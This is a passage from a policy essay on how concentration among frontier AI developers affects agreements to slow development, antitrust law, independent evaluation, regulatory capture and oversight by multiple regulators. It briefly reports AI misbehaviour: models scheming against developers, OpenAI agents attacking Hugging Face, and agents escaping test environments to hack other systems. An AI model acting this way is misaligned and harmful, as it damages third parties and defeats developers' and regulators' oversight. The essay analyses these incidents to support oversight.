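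These figures don't show that small developers are as careful as large ones, because all four companies are very large. Cheating is also only one kind of unsafe behaviour, and a model that never cheats might still help someone make a weapon.

### Whether a small group can agree to slow down

Developers should find it easier to agree on a safe pace when there are fewer of them. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would probably support a pause if every competitor joined, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In September Amodei called for slowing frontier development, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

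The agreement the companies signed that month was much weaker. According to Gan, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence committed Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia to safety controls and audits but set no penalties and no limit on speed.

On 30 November Anthropic slowed down unilaterally. Amodei (November 2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, while continuing smaller-scale research. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The AI Futures Project (December 2026), a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

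One developer's restraint could do more good if it led rivals to do the same. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect competitors to slow down when one firm convincingly commits to safety. In Gan's model, rivals also slow down, but by less than the first firm, so one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

On the same day, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on common limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures on that measure and offered to collaborate. But he argued in *Measuring model capabilities for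 pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the measure was easy to game and missed much of what makes models capable.

So even two developers that wanted a limit had not agreed on what to limit. Restraint is also harder to sustain when rivals can build up a hidden lead, as Fudenberg and Koh found in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Developers can build up such a lead because they use their newest models internally before releasing them.

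A pact among American companies would also leave out the Chinese developers who are a few months behind them. A six-week delay is shorter than that gap, but Gan's common rule adds 51 months. In that time, developers outside the agreement could easily catch up, unless they depended on copying American models. A small group of leaders can therefore slow development briefly, but a long slowdown would also require the developers behind them to take part.

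#### Antitrust law

Competition law limits what the companies can agree to without government involvement. American law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements to produce less. A promise between OpenAI and Anthropic to train more slowly or hold back products could look like an agreement of that kind, whatever its purpose. Agreeing on shared testing standards probably carries less legal risk. The ban doesn't apply to a company that decides alone to wait, as Anthropic did, because it has made no agreement.

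European law can punish companies for agreeing to limit technical progress, even when the agreement doesn't involve prices. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for colluding with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Judges might treat an agreement between AI developers more leniently, because it would hold back a technology that might harm the public rather than one that protects it. But a developer could reasonably hesitate to rely on that.

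Governments could remove the doubt by setting the limit themselves or by passing an exemption for narrow safety agreements. They would have reason to supervise such agreements closely, because a few firms that meet to agree on delaying a model can also use the meetings to agree on prices.

### Safety staff and paperwork

Differing rules could also affect how each developer handles safety, even if they drove nobody out of the market. The first law that requires a developer to test for catastrophic risks may force it to hire people who can run the tests. It may also give those people more authority, since a manager who ignores them risks a fine. A second law that requires the same tests but has the results reported on a different form mostly adds paperwork. In IFAC's survey of financial firms, 51% said differing rules had taken resources away from managing risk.

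On the earlier estimate, following ten regimes instead of one costs an extra $4.5 million a year, enough to employ nine specialists at $500,000 each. That would make little difference to Anthropic, but nine more safety researchers could make a large difference to a developer the size of MiniMax. Some of the additional rules may do more for safety than those researchers would, though. An independent audit like the one Illinois requires could reveal a problem that a developer's own staff had missed or could not get managers to fix.

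More safety staff may not help much if development continues at the same speed. When Gan raised the share of computing power that every developer used for safety research from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% under the common limit on research. The exact figures depend on the scenario, but the gap suggests that rules would improve safety more by giving safety staff the power to delay a model than by increasing their number.

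## Whether fewer developers would be easier to oversee

Safety staff who can delay a model still work for the company that wants to release it, whereas governments and independent evaluators do not. Their oversight leverage, meaning their power to learn what developers do and to change it, depends on whether they can see what happens inside a company, judge whether it is dangerous, and make the company act. Having fewer developers makes it easier to see inside each one, because scarce experts can spend longer there. It probably makes danger harder to judge, because there are fewer companies to compare, and it may leave governments facing companies that are too important to punish.

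### Seeing what happens inside

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. A model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. The danger also depends on how the company monitors its models, which evaluators cannot learn by testing the model alone. Apollo cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The behaviour arose much earlier in development than the stage at which outsiders would normally test a model.

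Evaluating an AI developer from the inside takes a lot of expert time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, staff and AI use, all to answer the single question of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

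Suppose the world had twelve people qualified to do such an assessment, each working 46 weeks a year. If they divided their time equally among twelve developers, each developer would get 46 person-weeks a year, enough for one assessment and part of another. With three developers, each would get 184 person-weeks, enough for six.

Bank supervisors' timesheets support this reasoning. *The Economics of Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2016) examines the hours that Federal Reserve supervisors spent on each bank. Supervisors spent more hours on larger and riskier banks, but one large bank took fewer hours than two banks half its size. *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (2022), by the same economists, identifies a drawback. After the 2008 crisis the Fed moved supervisors towards the largest banks, and the paper estimates that this raised average risk across all banks. If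 evaluators put nearly all their time into three leading AI developers, the developers a few months behind might get very little scrutiny.

The US government already focuses its AI testing on a few companies. According to CSIS, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The list includes the three developers with the strongest public models but not Meta or any Chinese company.

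#### What evaluators may look at and publish

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees what it calls employee-like access. They work in its offices on company equipment and can use internal tools much as its own risk assessment teams do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can see that material and tell the public what they conclude.

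Sam Altman promised similar access at OpenAI in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four groups: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo described its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, described its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

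| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in preset categories, and decides what falls into each | OpenAI may request them, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request them for non-public information |
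| Other limits on publishing | No veto | Nothing learned from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can prove it another way | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce says its access to OpenAI is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee outside OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

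The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious limit in the table, because outsiders cannot test those models themselves. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over the company will see them, but the public and most governments will not.

Even under METR's better terms, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they could still state their main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. When a British parliamentary committee asked for the redacted material, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused in a letter of 4 December, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for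 others to verify.

Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could speed up other developers. On that reasoning, a company with no rivals would have less to hide. Going from five developers to two would not have the same effect, because each would still have a close competitor and perhaps more to lose to it. Competition also makes developers careful about evaluators who work for several of them. METR has tested the internal monitoring systems of Anthropic and OpenAI, and it disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but a group that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target.

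### Judging what they find

Comparing a developer with others helps overseers judge its progress as well as its mistakes. METR measured Anthropic's progress with an index that combines many benchmarks, and found that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. If Anthropic had been the only developer, nobody would have known that the 1.9 needed explaining.

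METR had already compared companies more systematically. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating developer supplied its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and described how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then, after the companies had approved what it could disclose, one public report. Having more participants makes this kind of comparison more useful, as long as the evaluators have time for them all.

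Comparison also requires consistent methods. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that evaluators often use testing methods that make their results hard to compare, EconoTimes reports. A few developers could agree on common tests more easily than twenty could, but they might choose tests that are easy to pass.

#### Whether the evaluators are independent

Evaluators who rely on a company for access may hesitate to criticize it, but METR has criticized such a company at least once. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks of automating its own research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other problems, the report relied on a survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions.

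Anthropic has also loosened its control over what outside reviewers publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another of its risk reports for METR under older terms that let the company veto publication. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they report that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions.

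The blogger Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people for the job and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take back. The new terms, which Anthropic announced a month after this criticism, protect METR's right to publish, but Anthropic offered them voluntarily and could presumably withdraw them. The main weakness in Anthropic's comparison of METR to government bank examiners is that a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

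Money is less of a problem for METR. It accepted free computing from Anthropic for the assessment but no payment, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Other evaluators may be more tempted by developers' money. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

All these pressures grow as the number of developers falls. An evaluator that offends one developer loses a tenth of its access if it works with ten, and half if it works with two. With fewer developers, its staff would also have fewer places to look for their next job.

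### Making a developer change

Once evaluators find a problem, customers or governments have to make the developer fix it. Customers can do this only if they have another developer to switch to.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a developer that sells an AI system to a business. The developer chooses how much information to provide and how much to spend on preventing harm. The business then decides how closely to monitor the system. Monitoring takes effort, and it pays off only if the business can use what it finds to get compensation or leave. In the model, the developer provides just enough documentation to win the sale. Its spending on precautions depends on the penalty it expects if the system does harm:

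e = F × (H + A), up to a maximum of 0.6

Here e is the level of precaution, F is the size of the penalty, H is the pressure from documentation and the customer's monitoring, and A is the pressure from independent audits. The chance of harm is 0.6 − e. The table shows the paper's example, in which F is 1, and an added case with a weak audit, calculated from the same formulas.

| Switching supplier | Independent audit | Precaution | Chance of harm |
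|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | None | 0.23 | 37% |
| Easy | None | 0.33 | 27% |
| Hard | Weak (A = 0.2) | 0.41 | 19% |
| Easy | Strong (A = 1) | 0.60 | 0% |

The units are arbitrary, but the comparison is useful. Customers who can switch suppliers improve safety, and an industry with fewer developers would give them fewer alternatives. In the model, an independent auditor can more than make up for this. Even when switching is hard, an audit strength of about 0.42 would lead the developer to remove the risk entirely. So a concentrated industry need not be less safe if outsiders have firm rights to inspect it. But precaution also depends on F, and a developer that knows the government will never punish it takes no precaution (e = 0), however good the audit is.

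#### Companies that governments can't afford to punish

Punishing a company is harder when few others can do its work. Suppose five developers each serve a fifth of users and a government suspends one. The other four can absorb its customers if each expands by a quarter. If there are only two developers and each serves half of users, the other has to double in size, which it could not do quickly while chips are scarce.

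Having few firms in an industry may make it harder to punish one of them, as happened in auditing. In 2002 prosecutors charged Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest auditors, with obstructing justice, and the firm collapsed. Three years later KPMG, one of the remaining four, admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters. Prosecutors settled for $456 million and a promise of reform instead of taking the firm to trial. Many observers suspected that prosecutors feared leaving only three large auditors.

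Governments are also customers of AI developers, and CSIS notes that the US government works with most of the leading ones. An agency that relied on one company's models to defend its networks would hesitate to suspend them. Dependence can also be milder. In the same letter that refused Parliament the full METR report, White praised Anthropic's work with Britain's AI Security Institute. An institute that relies on developers' goodwill for its early access has a reason not to antagonize them.

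No developer seems to have reached this position yet. The June 2026 directive took Anthropic's newest models away from all its customers, but they could turn to OpenAI or Google in the meantime. The government might have hesitated more if those customers had had no alternative.

### Capture and lobbying

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the companies it regulates. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, gives the standard explanation that a rule's benefits to an industry go to a few companies while its costs are spread thinly over the public, so the companies try harder to shape it. He expects large technology firms to write much of the law meant to restrain them, and would rather leave AI to courts applying general rules on fraud and injury. But those rules mostly apply after harm has occurred, so they are poorly suited to preventing a catastrophe.

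A small industry can also organize against regulation more easily. Suppose a proposed law would cost developers $100 million a year in total, and a campaign to stop it would cost $20 million. If twenty developers split the law's cost equally, each would save only $5 million in the first year by stopping it, and would prefer that somebody else paid for the campaign. If there were only two, each would save $50 million and could profitably fund the campaign alone.

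Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a study of regulatory capture in the United States. The experts worried mainly about weak regulation or none at all. Fifteen mentioned companies' power to set the agenda, thirteen their advocacy, and ten their influence over academic research. The study reports informed opinions about how capture could happen and does not measure how much has happened.

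New York's RAISE Act originally required outside evaluations of frontier models, but CSIS reports that this requirement met fierce opposition and the signed version left it out. California's legislators added a similar requirement to S.B. 53 in July 2025 but removed it before passing the bill, so companies there have to disclose only whether they used an outside evaluator. The two lightest frameworks CSIS compared were Anthropic's own proposal and the Seoul commitments, which probably reflect weeks of negotiation with companies. CSIS thinks the companies may simply have wanted flexibility. Industry opposition doesn't always succeed, since Illinois made audits mandatory.

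AI companies have become much more active in politics. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, according to MIT Technology Review. Leading the Future, a campaign group with money from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million and opposed state AI rules. Anthropic, by contrast, announced in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. After the November midterms, Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety ones well.

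Large sums therefore did not secure the result that most of the industry's donors wanted, at least in that election. Anthropic could fund the opposing side because it was a separate company with its own view of regulation. If a developer on one side bought a developer on the other, legislators would lose an informed source of disagreement.

### Several regulators as a safeguard

Incompatible rules usually come with several regulators, which may be their greatest benefit. Even if one government depends on a developer or sympathizes with it, another may not.

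American banking allows an unusually clean comparison of regulators because state-chartered banks have long alternated between federal and state examiners on a fixed schedule, and both use the same rating system. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal examiners. States whose supervisors were especially lenient compared with federal ones had more bank failures.

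The economists' evidence suggested that state examiners were lenient because they gave more weight to the local economy and, to some extent, because they had fewer resources. It showed no sign that they were lenient in the hope of getting jobs at the banks. A government that hosts a leading AI developer has similar economic reasons to go easy on it, since it stands to lose jobs and tax revenue, and perhaps a lead over a rival country. Foreign regulators have less at stake and may judge the company more severely, perhaps too severely if they want to help a competitor at home.

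The drawback of the second opinion was that state examiners partly reversed the federal downgrades by raising ratings more often. A bank could reasonably wait for the next examiner instead of fixing a problem. An AI developer could likewise use one government's approval to argue against another's objections.

Companies may also choose the most lenient regulator. In 2007 Countrywide, then the largest mortgage lender in the United States, moved its bank to the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency known for lenient supervision. Within a year Countrywide was in such trouble that it had to sell itself to Bank of America, and Congress later abolished the agency. AI developers have less freedom to choose their regulator where a law applies based on where their customers are, as the EU's does, because moving the head office doesn't exempt them. Models that they train and use only internally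 have no customers to trigger such a law, so developers have more freedom over those.

Several regulators are probably harder to capture than one, and Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that companies spent less on lobbying under fragmented oversight. But an AI developer may need to win over only one regulator if it can block the others, for example by classifying information they have requested.

#### The EU and the two leading American developers

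The European Commission gained enforcement powers in August 2026 and may soon test how much a second regulator can do with them. On 4 December, Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

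The Commission could fine Anthropic up to 3% of its annual revenue. At the pace of the third quarter of 2026, that revenue would be about $67 billion and the maximum fine about $2 billion, slightly more than Anthropic's adjusted operating profit for that quarter. The Commission can also fine a company for withholding information, so it is in a stronger position than the British committee, which had little practical means of punishing Anthropic's refusal.

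The Commission may lack authority over these incidents. Some lawyers argue, according to The Next Web, that the AI Act's research exemption covers tests of models not yet on the market. If they are right, the Commission has strong powers over finished products but few over the development stage where Apollo thinks the worst risks arise. Evaluators inside the companies would then see more than the regulator but have less power.

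Anthropic or OpenAI could respond to a European Commission demand it disliked by keeping its newest models out of Europe, as Meta and Apple have done with some of their products. As long as Google also sells a leading model there, either company would lose customers by leaving, so the Commission can hold to its demand despite the threat. If only one frontier developer remained, Europe would have to accept its terms or go without frontier models.
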